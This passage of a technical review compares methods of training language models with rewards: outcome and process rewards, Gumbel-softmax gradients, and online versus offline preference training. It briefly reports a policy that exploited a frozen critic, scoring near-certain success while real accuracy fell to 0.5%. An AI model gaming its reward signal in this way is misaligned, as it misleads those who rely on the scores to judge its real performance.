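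The result also covers only the number of samples needed, not the time it takes to find the best-fitting reward function, and standard training methods such as PPO and GRPO don't follow this procedure. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to a learner that collects its own data. They prove that outcome rewards are again almost as good as per-step rewards when a modest set of situations covers everything the policies can reach. But their general algorithm has to solve a nested optimisation problem that they describe as computationally inefficient. Their simpler algorithm for deterministic transitions, as in text generation, still requires a search over value functions.

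Chen and colleagues also found two-step tasks that are much harder to learn when the learner sees only the total reward. A formula with $d$ parameters determines the rewards in these tasks. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs roughly $d^2$ attempts, but with only the total, the number grows exponentially in $d$. The difficulty comes from having to work out two nonlinear rewards from their sum, since two steps are too few for length to be the cause.

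In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns and each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is $N$ tokens long and drawn from a vocabulary of $k$ tokens. An outcome reward shows whether the whole response is correct, while a process reward shows after each token whether the response is correct so far. If the original model has almost no chance of solving a prompt, the number of checks can grow exponentially with response length under outcome rewards, as $k^N$, but only linearly under process rewards, as $Nk$. For 20 binary tokens, $k^N$ is about a million and $Nk$ is 40.

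Outcome rewards don't require exponential computation for prompts that the original model already solves with reasonable probability. The paper contrasts its result with that of Jia and colleagues, describing the barrier as computational rather than statistical. Its comparison of outcome and process rewards also favors process rewards, because it assumes a single correct text and a checker that can confirm every token, which few real tasks have.

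Emadi reaches an exponential cost by another route. Suppose each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step by a factor $\eta$ below 1. After $n$ outcomes, a learner can evaluate only steps within about

$$\frac{\log(n\Delta^2)}{\log(1/\eta)}$$

steps of the end, where $\Delta^2$ measures how strong the difference is to begin with. With 10,000 outcomes, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.85$, the limit is 47 steps, and doubling the number of outcomes adds only about four more. Emadi notes that the ratio $C$ in this setting grows exponentially with length, which is why the result doesn't contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues.

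The blurring assumption won't hold for every task. When a model can easily recover from an early mistake, as Gemma-2-9B usually did in primary-school mathematics, the outcome contains little information about the mistake. But the mistake also has little effect on the reward, so its true advantage is small and missing it barely changes the policy gradient. In the 100-token example, the first token determines the reward from 99 steps away without any blurring. That token is easy to identify from outcome scores because it is the only one that always matches the reward.

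## Experiments that replace sampled tokens with differentiable ones

The score-function estimator does not use the derivatives that a reward model could supply. In the 100-token example, where the reward equals the first token, a suitable reward network has a derivative of 1 for that token and 0 for the other 99. A gradient built from these derivatives would give the irrelevant tokens no credit, without a critic or extra rollouts. However, the choice of each token is discrete, so the gradient cannot pass through it to the policy. Researchers have tried to make this choice smooth since at least 2015.

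### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) separates the noise from a choice among categories, much as Williams did for a draw from a normal distribution. It starts with the Gumbel-max trick, an older way of sampling a token. For each token $i$ in the vocabulary, the computer draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, computes the noise $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$ and adds it to the logit $z_i$. It then outputs the token with the largest sum. Each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability, as in ordinary sampling, but all the randomness comes from noise that doesn't depend on the weights.

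Picking the largest sum still causes jumps. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces that step with a softmax:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{e^{(z_i+g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j+g_j)/\tau}}$$

The result is a set of weights that add up to one, and the model reads the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings instead of a single token. The temperature $\tau$ sets how close the mixture is to a single token. (The sampling temperature $T$ is different, because it changes the probabilities themselves.) Suppose that after "The dog chased" the random numbers for "cat", "ball" and "car" are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3:

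| Token | Logit | Noise | Sum | Weight, $\tau=2$ | Weight, $\tau=1$ | Weight, $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.37 | 2.37 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| ball | 1.0 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| car | 0.1 | −0.19 | −0.09 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Ordinary sampling would output "ball". At $\tau = 1$, the relaxed model instead continues from a mixed embedding that is 69% "ball", 29% "cat" and 2% "car". This mixture doesn't correspond to any word, and the model never received it as input during pretraining.

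The straight-through version avoids feeding such mixtures to the model. It writes the real token "ball" in the forward pass, when the network computes its output, but uses the derivatives of the mixture in the backward pass. In code, the token's representation is

$$y = y_{\text{hard}} - \text{stop}(\tilde{y}) + \tilde{y}$$

where "stop" makes the software treat its contents as a constant. The last two terms cancel in value, which leaves the real token, but only the final term has a derivative.

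### Bias and noise

Both versions give the gradient of something slightly different from the expected reward. The error is easy to calculate in the two-option model, where token a has probability 0.2 and reward 1, token b has reward 0, and the true gradient is 0.16. If $y$ is the weight on a, the two reward networks from before compute $y$ and $y^2$, which give the same reward for every real token.

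| Estimator | $\tau$ | Average gradient, network $y$ | Average gradient, network $y^2$ | Standard deviation, network $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | 1 | 0.138 | 0.101 | 0.08 |
| Relaxation | 0.1 | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.49 |
| Straight-through | 1 | 0.138 | 0.074 | 0.08 |
| Straight-through | 0.1 | 0.160 | 0.147 | 0.49 |
| Score function, baseline 0.2 | – | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.24 |

At $\tau = 1$ the relaxed gradients are much less noisy than REINFORCE's, but they are too small and depend on how the reward network scores mixtures of tokens that the model will never write. Lowering the temperature removes most of the bias but makes the gradients noisier than REINFORCE's. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) notes that the relaxed estimator's variance grows without limit as $\tau$ approaches zero. Jang and colleagues recommend starting at a high temperature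 and lowering it during training, but not to zero.

*Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) explains the bias of the basic straight-through method, which uses the softmax probabilities without Gumbel noise. On average, this method predicts the effect of swapping one token for another by assuming that the reward's slope at the written token stays constant. For the network $y^2$, the slope is 2 at a and 0 at b. When the model writes a, switching to b appears to lower the reward by 2 instead of 1, and when it writes b, switching to a appears to leave the reward unchanged. A newer estimator, ReinMax, averages the slopes at both tokens, which is exactly right for $y^2$, but it is noisier. In Wang and Bui's measurements on a small image model, the standard deviation was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through.

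Some bias may be worth accepting when responses are long. In the 100-token example, with separate logits and a reward network that returns the first token's weight, the relaxation at $\tau = 1$ gives that token an average gradient of 0.17 instead of the true 0.25. The other 99 tokens get exactly zero. The squared noise is 0.2 times the squared signal, compared with 99 times for equal credit with a baseline.

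Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, found a similar pattern in practice. One network received a photograph and sent a message of up to 14 symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, and another network had to use the message to pick out the photograph from 128. With longer messages, networks trained with the straight-through method communicated more successfully than those trained with REINFORCE, which usually needed five times as many updates to converge. REINFORCE did better when messages were a single symbol. Havrylov and Titov suggest that its lack of bias mattered more than its noise in this easier case. The plain relaxation did well in training, but its success rate fell by as much as 20% when the networks had to use real symbols. But both networks started from random weights, which is much harder for REINFORCE than starting from a pretrained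 language model.

### An early test on language tasks

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues made an early comparison on text in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), before the Gumbel-softmax existed. They trained small recurrent networks, which read and write one word at a time, to write headlines for news articles, translate German talks into English and caption photographs. The outputs were at most 25 words long for translation and 15 for the other tasks.

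The baseline was training with cross-entropy, the loss that SFT uses. A second method, Data as Demonstrator (DAD), sometimes fed the network its own previous word instead of the reference word, to reduce exposure bias. A third, end-to-end backpropagation, fed the network a weighted mixture of its $k$ most probable words. Because the mixture involved no random draw, errors on later words could pass back through it to earlier predictions.

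Their main proposal was MIXER, short for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce. The network first learned by cross-entropy alone. Training then switched to REINFORCE for the last two or three words of each output and kept cross-entropy for the rest. The REINFORCE part grew by two or three words at a time until it covered the whole output. The reward was the score used in testing, either BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference text, or ROUGE-2, which measures the share of the reference's word pairs that the output contains.

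| Task (measure) | Cross-entropy | DAD | Backpropagation through top-$k$ words | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

Backpropagation through the mixture did no better than cross-entropy on translation and slightly worse on the other two tasks. MIXER did best on all three. REINFORCE from random weights did not converge in a reasonable time, so the gradual start was necessary.

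The comparison in the table does not isolate the effect of the gradient estimator, because the methods also had different objectives. Backpropagation through the mixture used the cross-entropy loss against the reference text, while MIXER optimised the test score itself. BLEU and ROUGE have no derivatives, so the smooth method could not have used them as rewards. In translation, DAD achieved most of MIXER's gain without any reward, so the benefit in that task may have come largely from practice on the network's own words. Ranzato and colleagues showed that a smooth mixture alone was not enough, but they did not test whether a differentiable reward model would have made it work.

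### GRADE

Nel (*GRADE*, December 2025) ran that test on a modern language model. The task was to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. The reward model was a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter open model, with a small classifier that Nel trained on 5,000 reviews to tell positive from negative. The policy was also Qwen3-4B, trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves the original weights fixed.

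At each position the policy draws Gumbel noise, forms the mixture and passes on either the mixture itself or, in the straight-through version, a real token with the mixture's derivatives. After at most 64 new tokens, the reward model scores the result. Backpropagation then runs from the score back through the reward model and every generation step to the policy's weights. All methods used the same learning rate and KL penalty strength, and trained for 250 updates of 16 responses each. Nel tested the final models on prompts from 25,000 held-out reviews.

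| Method | Test reward | Standard deviation of gradients |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE, straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| GRADE, plain relaxation | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| PPO | 0.510 | – |

The straight-through version clearly outperformed the plain relaxation. The plain relaxation was unstable, with gradient norms that sometimes exceeded 200. Its reward stayed near 0.35 in training but reached 0.590 in testing, perhaps because the reward model scored blended embeddings in training and real words in testing.

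The result is encouraging for short text, but the comparison with reinforcement learning is weak. The REINFORCE policy ended with a KL divergence near zero from the reference model, so it had hardly changed, while the straight-through policy reached about 10 to 12. Part of the straight-through policy's advantage may be that it had optimised the reward harder, and the baselines might have caught up with a higher learning rate or more updates. Nel tested statistical significance on rewards from the last fifth of training, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if the whole experiment were repeated.

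Nel attributes the success to low gradient noise. But if a method's gradients are all 14 times smaller, their standard deviation is also 14 times smaller without the method being any more precise, so the comparison must include the average gradient too. Nel also sketches a proof that the relaxed gradient is never noisier than the policy gradient. The two-option example contradicts this, since at $\tau = 0.1$ the relaxed gradient has a standard deviation of 0.49, against 0.32 for the score-function estimator even without a baseline.

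The experiment didn't test low temperatures, because $\tau$ was meant to fall from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 updates but training stopped after 250, at about 1.82. At that temperature, "ball" would get only a little over half the weight in the "dog chased" example. The good result therefore came from gradients with low noise and potentially large bias. That bias may matter little in this task, since many words make a review more positive and a blend of "good" and "great" probably scores much like either. It could matter more in arithmetic, where a blend of "7" and "8" has no meaning.

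GRADE changes how training computes the gradient from a rollout, but it still generates a new response for every prompt in every update. In this experiment, the straight-through version took about two hours on one processor, compared with one hour for REINFORCE.

### Long responses and rewards without derivatives

No published test appears to have extended GRADE to responses of hundreds or thousands of tokens. One difficulty is memory, because GRADE has to store or recompute every calculation from the first token to the score, including the reward model's. A policy gradient needs only the finished text and its score, so developers can discard the calculations from generation and scoring, then run the policy once over the finished text, at all positions in parallel, to get the gradient. With a vocabulary of 32,000, GRADE's mixture weights alone come to about 2 million numbers for 64 tokens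 and 320 million for 10,000. Nel makes the weights manageable by keeping only the 256 most probable tokens at each position, but the stored network activations still grow with length.

A long chain of derivatives can also become unstable. If each generation step enlarged the gradient by 10%, the gradient would grow about 450-fold over 64 steps and more than $10^{41}$-fold over 1,000. Real factors vary from step to step, but gradients backpropagated through long sequences can explode in this way, or vanish if the factors are mostly below 1.

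It is also unclear how much a long response would gain from the extra path. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, point out that ordinary policy-gradient training already sends derivatives from later positions to earlier ones through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer reads its earlier internal states. It omits only the route through the identity of the sampled token. They bound the size of this missing part by a constant times $\sqrt{H/\log|V|}$, where $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the token choice and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The missing part is therefore small when the model is almost sure of its next token.

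Smooth approximations are worst for the tokens the model is uncertain about, which are the ones where it has a real choice to make. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes this point about diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once over several steps. The mismatch between mixtures and real tokens is greatest in the early steps, when most tokens are still undecided, so the paper adjusts the reward gradients according to the model's uncertainty.

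Much of current training can't use this method even for short responses, because of how the responses are scored. Neither an answer-checking program nor a human judge can read a plain mixture of tokens. The straight-through version gives them real text, but their scores still have no derivative to backpropagate. A neural reward model is differentiable, but it must share the policy's vocabulary, since otherwise the mixture weights don't match its embeddings.

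Researchers have used Gumbel-softmax mixtures in reasoning with checked answers, but they estimate the gradient differently. In *SofT-GRPO* (2025), a model reasons in mixtures and then writes its answer in ordinary tokens. The training treats the Gumbel values behind each mixture as the model's actions, as *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) explains. These values have a known probability density, so a GRPO-style update can make them more likely when the final answer is right. This is again the score-function estimator, applied to continuous values instead of tokens.

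### Models that generate in continuous steps

Diffusion models generate images as continuous output, so no token choice blocks the gradient. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image remains, and each step is a smooth function of the one before. AlignProp, the method in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), backpropagated through these steps to train Stable Diffusion to score higher on aesthetic quality and on matching the prompt. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) likens the method to backpropagation through time, the standard way to train recurrent networks. Backpropagating through all the steps made the model collapse, so AlignProp stops after a randomly chosen number of them.

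DNA and protein sequences are made of discrete letters, much as text is made of tokens, but their alphabets are far smaller. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* introduced DRAKES, which uses the Gumbel-softmax to pass reward gradients through the whole generation process. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods* (Zekri and Boullé, 2025) introduced a policy-gradient method, SEPO, and compared it with DRAKES on 200-letter DNA sequences. The reward was a neural network's prediction of how strongly a sequence would activate genes in a line of human liver cells. DRAKES reached a median reward of 5.61, or 6.44 without its KL penalty, and SEPO reached 7.55.

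The experiment should have suited DRAKES, because the reward was differentiable and the alphabet had four letters. SEPO's sequences were less like natural ones in the frequency of three-letter patterns, with a correlation of 0.50 compared with 0.89 for DRAKES with its penalty, but they looked more natural when measured by their probability under the original model. The experiment suggests that less gradient noise doesn't guarantee a higher reward, although the two methods balanced reward and realism differently.

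Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, use a model that refines the embeddings of a whole response over up to 64 steps and converts them into tokens only at the end. A program then checks the answer. Because the checker has no derivative, they train a critic to predict from the partly refined embeddings whether the answer will be right, and backpropagate its prediction through one refinement step. They tested a 105-million-parameter model on four kinds of puzzle and, for comparison, trained GPT-2, which is about the same size and generates ordinary tokens.

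| Accuracy (%) | Countdown | Sudoku | Knights and Knaves | Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous model after SFT | 42.8 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 44.0 |
| + score-function training | 42.6 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 47.4 |
| + backpropagation through the best critic | 49.7 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-2 after SFT | 45.1 | 0.8 | 92.7 | 28.0 |
| + score-function training | 60.9 | 0.8 | 92.8 | 46.7 |

Before this training began, the researchers also measured how reliable each gradient was on Game24 by splitting a set of rollouts in half and checking whether the two halves gave similar gradient directions. The two halves agreed for the critic's gradients once there were at least 256 rollouts. The continuous model's score-function gradients were indistinguishable from noise even with 2,048 rollouts, while GPT-2's became distinguishable at 1,024. The score-function estimator therefore needed fewer rollouts for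 GPT-2's token choices than for noise spread over thousands of continuous numbers, so the continuous model's gains from backpropagation may not carry over to a model that writes tokens.

The critic also needed continual updates during training. When Han and colleagues stopped updating it, the policy learned to produce embeddings that the critic rated as almost certain successes, while actual accuracy on Game24 fell to 0.5%. GRADE's reward model was also frozen, and backpropagating through a frozen scorer is an efficient way to find inputs that it scores wrongly.

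## Experiments that compare sampled responses with fixed data

In standard RLHF, the model can learn about people's preferences only from comparisons they made before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses and a fixed network scores them. Panchenko points out in *RLHF without RL* that training acquires no new data at this stage. Developers might therefore skip this sampling and train the model directly on the comparisons, which would avoid noisy gradient estimates and the compute needed to generate responses.

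This objection to sampling applies only when the scorer is fixed. If people label new responses during training, or a program checks each new answer, sampled responses can supply information that the stored data lacks. Sampling is hardest to justify when the reward model learned from the same comparisons that developers could have used directly. Researchers have studied this case by comparing offline training, which uses a fixed set of responses, with online training, which generates new ones.

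### Direct preference optimization

The best-known offline method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the RLHF objective itself. The derivation starts from the earlier formula for the best policy, $\pi^*$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

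Nobody can compute the normalising constant $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ and dropping $Z(x)$ gives the policy an implied reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. The reward model's loss then becomes a loss for the policy:

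$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Both responses are stored text, so backpropagation works just as it does in SFT. Training needs no rollouts, separate reward model or score-function estimator.

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. The weight shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The implied rewards then differ by $0.1 \times \log 4 = 0.14$, which corresponds to a 53% chance of choosing the preferred response. For a gap of one point, or a 73% chance, the ratio of their probabilities must change by a factor of about 22,000.

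Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that it matched or beat RLHF with PPO. Their method still begins by sampling two responses to each prompt from the reference model and having people compare them. If the compared responses came from elsewhere, they first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred ones to reduce the mismatch. DPO therefore removes the need to keep sampling as the model changes, but it works best when the stored responses resemble the model's output at the start of training.

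### What the stored responses must cover

The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the stored pairs. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C. The reward fitted to people's preferences is one point higher for A than for B, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy gives A a probability of 0.73 and B 0.27. A policy that gives A 0.073, B 0.027 and C 0.90 has the same DPO loss, because the stored pairs contain only A and B and the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities.

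*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proved that DPO can fail even if the implied rewards themselves, not just their differences, are almost right. Suppose they are 0.1 too low for both A and B, with $\beta = 0.1$. Each response then has $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its ideal probability, and the missing 63% goes to C. Since the reference model never produces C, the KL penalty is infinite. A real softmax model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty would be large but finite.

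Song and colleagues show that offline training is safe under a condition called global coverage, which requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\pi(y \mid x) \le C_{\text{glo}}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

for every policy $\pi$ and every response. The shortfall from the best policy is then at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implied reward. This is an extremely demanding condition for text. It includes policies that always write the reference model's least likely response, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least as large as the number of possible responses. For the 24-token continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, that is about $10^{113}$.

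Online RLHF needs this inequality only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. The policy stays within that range because training computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference model can raise the reward by at most $2R$. The best policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference model, so its KL divergence can't exceed $2R/\beta$.

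The proof relies on bounded scores as well as sampling. If a reward model could give C an unlimited score, RLHF would fail on the same example. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that the constant for nearby policies, though never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$, can grow exponentially with the allowed divergence.

A hybrid method called HyPO tests whether a better penalty would help. It runs DPO on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh, unscored samples. On summaries of forum posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, a 2.8-billion-parameter model won 50.5% of comparisons with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO. Its divergence from the reference model was also lower with HyPO, at 49 compared with 69 for DPO. Fresh samples therefore helped even without a reward, although HyPO still won less often than PPO.

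Assigning more probability to unseen responses can also be useful. In an example adapted from the same paper, a model writes short, medium and long answers a third of the time each, and a single weight controls length. The data compares only short with medium answers, and people prefer medium. If training adds 1 to the logit for medium, the shared weight adds 2 to the logit for long. The probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so both kinds of answer in the data become rarer. This is an improvement if people would have liked long answers best, and a mistake otherwise. Researchers have often seen DPO lower the probability of both the preferred and rejected responses, and they can't determine from the loss alone whether the change is an improvement.

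### Proofs that both methods reach the same policy

Swamy and colleagues made the objection to sampling precise. Their simplest case has no reference model, and reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. A policy can act as a reward model if we score each response by the log-probability the policy gives it. Suppose the available reward models are exactly those that policies can produce this way.

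Offline training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ whose scores best fit the comparisons. Reward modelling minimises the same loss over the same set of functions, so it finds the same scores, $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. The policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy is proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, which equals $\hat\pi$, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that offline training already found. A second theorem extends the result to DPO with a reference model, provided that the network can represent the best policies exactly.

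These results hold for any number of comparisons and any coverage. This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, but they assume that the reward model's scores are bounded. The rewards implied by DPO are unbounded, so the two sets of reward functions are not equivalent.

Swamy and colleagues also appeal to the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that no calculation on data can add information about where the data came from. A reward model fitted to comparisons therefore can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and labelling new samples with it doesn't add any. But information is only one limit on learning. The theorems assume that training finds the exact optimum, and don't cover how many comparisons a network needs to learn a good approximation.

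### A controlled test on summaries

To test whether the equivalence holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts in at most 53 tokens, using about 93,000 human comparisons. The offline runs applied DPO to these comparisons. For the online runs, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The offline and online runs used the same optimiser and settings.

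With GPT-4o as the judge, online training did better in every experiment of this kind. When the team varied the number of human comparisons, the gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. A second pass over the offline data did not close the gap. A round of online training with no new human labels also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO.

The policy generated all the "online" samples before the round began, so they were only partly fresh. It also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes responses much less random than usual. The experiment shows that new responses from the starting model can help, but it doesn't measure the benefit of sampling again after every update.

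Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the model itself are inherently more useful | A theoretical argument, since the labels contain no new information | No clear mechanism |
| Offline training drifts too far from the reference | Both methods used the same regulariser; HyPO's extra penalty did not close the gap with PPO | At most a partial explanation |
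| Extra samples make optimisation easier | New prompts nearly tripled the online data | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | All comparisons came from the SFT model, with GPT-4o as labeller | Online training still improved the DPO model |
| Reward models generalise better to new text | Three kinds of reward model judged familiar and new summaries | True, but they were also better on familiar text |
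| Judging is simpler to learn than writing | Two tasks made judging and writing similarly difficult | The gap almost disappeared |

In the test with GPT-4o labels, online training that started from the SFT model only roughly matched offline DPO when the fixed pairs came from that same model. Both methods were then learning from the same kind of text. Online training helped only when it continued from the DPO model, which supplied new text. This suggests that the source of the responses matters, although Swamy and colleagues doubt that explanation.

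The test of generalisation compared an ordinary reward model with two that used a policy's log-probabilities as scores, one with a reference model, as in DPO, and one without. The ordinary reward model was best at predicting held-out human choices, and the DPO version was worst. The ranking was the same when each model picked the best of many new summaries. Generalisation to new text can't fully explain the gap, because the difference was already present on familiar text.

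### Is judging simpler than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good judge is simpler to learn than a good writer. In their maze example, judging a path only requires checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every point. Similarly, an ordinary reward model can give a finished summary a single score, whereas DPO's score is a sum of token log-probabilities, each of which has to account for everything that might follow the token.

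On this account, reward modelling finds a fairly simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that does well by that rule. The whole procedure therefore searches only policies that are optimal for simple rules, while offline training searches all policies and needs more data to choose among them. The equivalence theorem doesn't rule this out, because training can favour simpler functions under one method even when both methods have equally large sets of functions available.

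Some of the evidence fits the idea that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. The team then tried two tasks in which judging should be no easier than writing. For two-word summaries, online training added at most about 1 point to the win rate. In the other task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap with a reference summary. A judge would have to know each reference summary, and could then write it out. Online training did not improve the score on this task, although another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly.

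Both tasks also changed other things. Two-word summaries had a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that reduces the number of possible responses from about $10^{249}$ to $10^{23}$, so coverage also becomes a smaller problem. Mistakes also have less text to build up in. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that can't see the reference summary may give poor labels. The proposed explanation also predicts that the gap should vanish with enough human comparisons, but it stayed about the same as the team added data. The team suggests that 93,000 comparisons are far too few to see the effect. The test results fit the explanation, but they would also fit others, and all the experiments concern one task and fairly small models.

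### Earlier comparisons

Experiments from 2024 had already found that online training did better than offline training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using the same loss, IPO, which pushes the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses towards a fixed target. The experiments used four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online policies generally had higher win rates, as judged by a separate preference model, and their best win rates were also higher. The comparison favoured offline training by including many hyperparameter settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, but it did not equalise the compute used.

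Tang and colleagues tested whether poor coverage, low-quality data, weak classification, the type of loss or small policies could explain the gap, and none did so convincingly. By coverage they meant the variety of responses in the data, not the ratio in Song and colleagues' theorem. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at identifying the preferred response in a pair, but they wrote worse responses. Offline training improved when the data came from a model close to the starting policy, which is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' test on GPT-4o labels.

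Song and colleagues summarise two more studies from that year. Tajwar and colleagues found that the best approach combined fresh samples with a loss that contrasts good and bad responses. Xu and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO, and argued that DPO's loss allows some undesirable policies that PPO rules out.

### The same filter on fresh and stored samples

SFT on a model's own successful responses is equivalent to a policy gradient with 0/1 rewards, so researchers can keep the SFT loss and vary only the age of the samples. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, while training two reasoning models to write shorter solutions. The models had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran SFT only on solutions that were correct and at most 3,500 tokens long.

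The table shows average accuracy and length on five mathematics benchmarks. CRST runs SFT on a fixed set of the model's own short solutions. ThinkPrune is a reinforcement learning method that also rewards correct answers within a length limit.

| Method | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.0 | 10,178 | 73.3 | 8,199 |
| CRST | 55.6 | 7,892 | 71.6 | 8,089 |
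| ThinkPrune | 56.8 | 2,806 | 69.7 | 4,188 |
| On-policy SFT | 59.9 | 2,186 | 72.8 | 2,454 |

These methods differ in several ways, so Zhao and colleagues also built an off-policy version with the same filter. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each problem, generating enough for 50 updates at a time, and then trained on the ones that passed the filter. It did this seven times, for 350 updates in total. On the MATH-500 benchmark, on-policy SFT quickly shortened the solutions and kept its accuracy, while the off-policy version shortened them only modestly and lost substantial accuracy.

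This is direct evidence that fresh samples matter, though it comes from one model and one benchmark. Theory predicts the slow shortening, because repeated training on stored successes keeps a model close to the version that generated them. This effect does not explain why accuracy fell.

Changing the sampling temperature also creates a mismatch, since the responses no longer follow the probabilities used to compute the gradient. At temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6, solutions became much too short and accuracy dropped, sometimes collapsing. At 1.2 and 1.5, training failed to converge, so only 1.0 worked. Fresh samples weren't enough to keep training stable. When the team divided each solution's loss by its length, which gives short solutions larger updates per token, training collapsed after about 250 updates.

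### Sampling one token at a time

*One-Token Rollout* (Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, OTR, that uses less compute by sampling single tokens instead of whole responses. The model reads a fixed demonstration and samples 256 candidates for the next token at every position. A candidate earns a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstration and −0.1 otherwise. Training then moves to the next position in the demonstration, whatever the model sampled.

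The researchers trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. OTR beat SFT on average for all five. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the gains ranged from 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 8.6 for Qwen3-4B, whose SFT version scored below the original model. OTR also did better on average on code and general reasoning tests. It added almost no training time, with one run taking 2 hours 7 minutes instead of 2 hours 6.

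Ming and colleagues present this as evidence for the value of on-policy data, but the average gradient can be worked out without sampling. Let $v$ be the demonstration's token and $\pi(v)$ the probability the model gives it. Suppose the candidates come from the model's ordinary distribution, and incorrect ones earn $b$. Subtracting $b$ from every reward doesn't change the average gradient, as with any baseline. Only matches then have a reward, and the average gradient is

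$$(1-b)\;\pi(v)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi(v)$$

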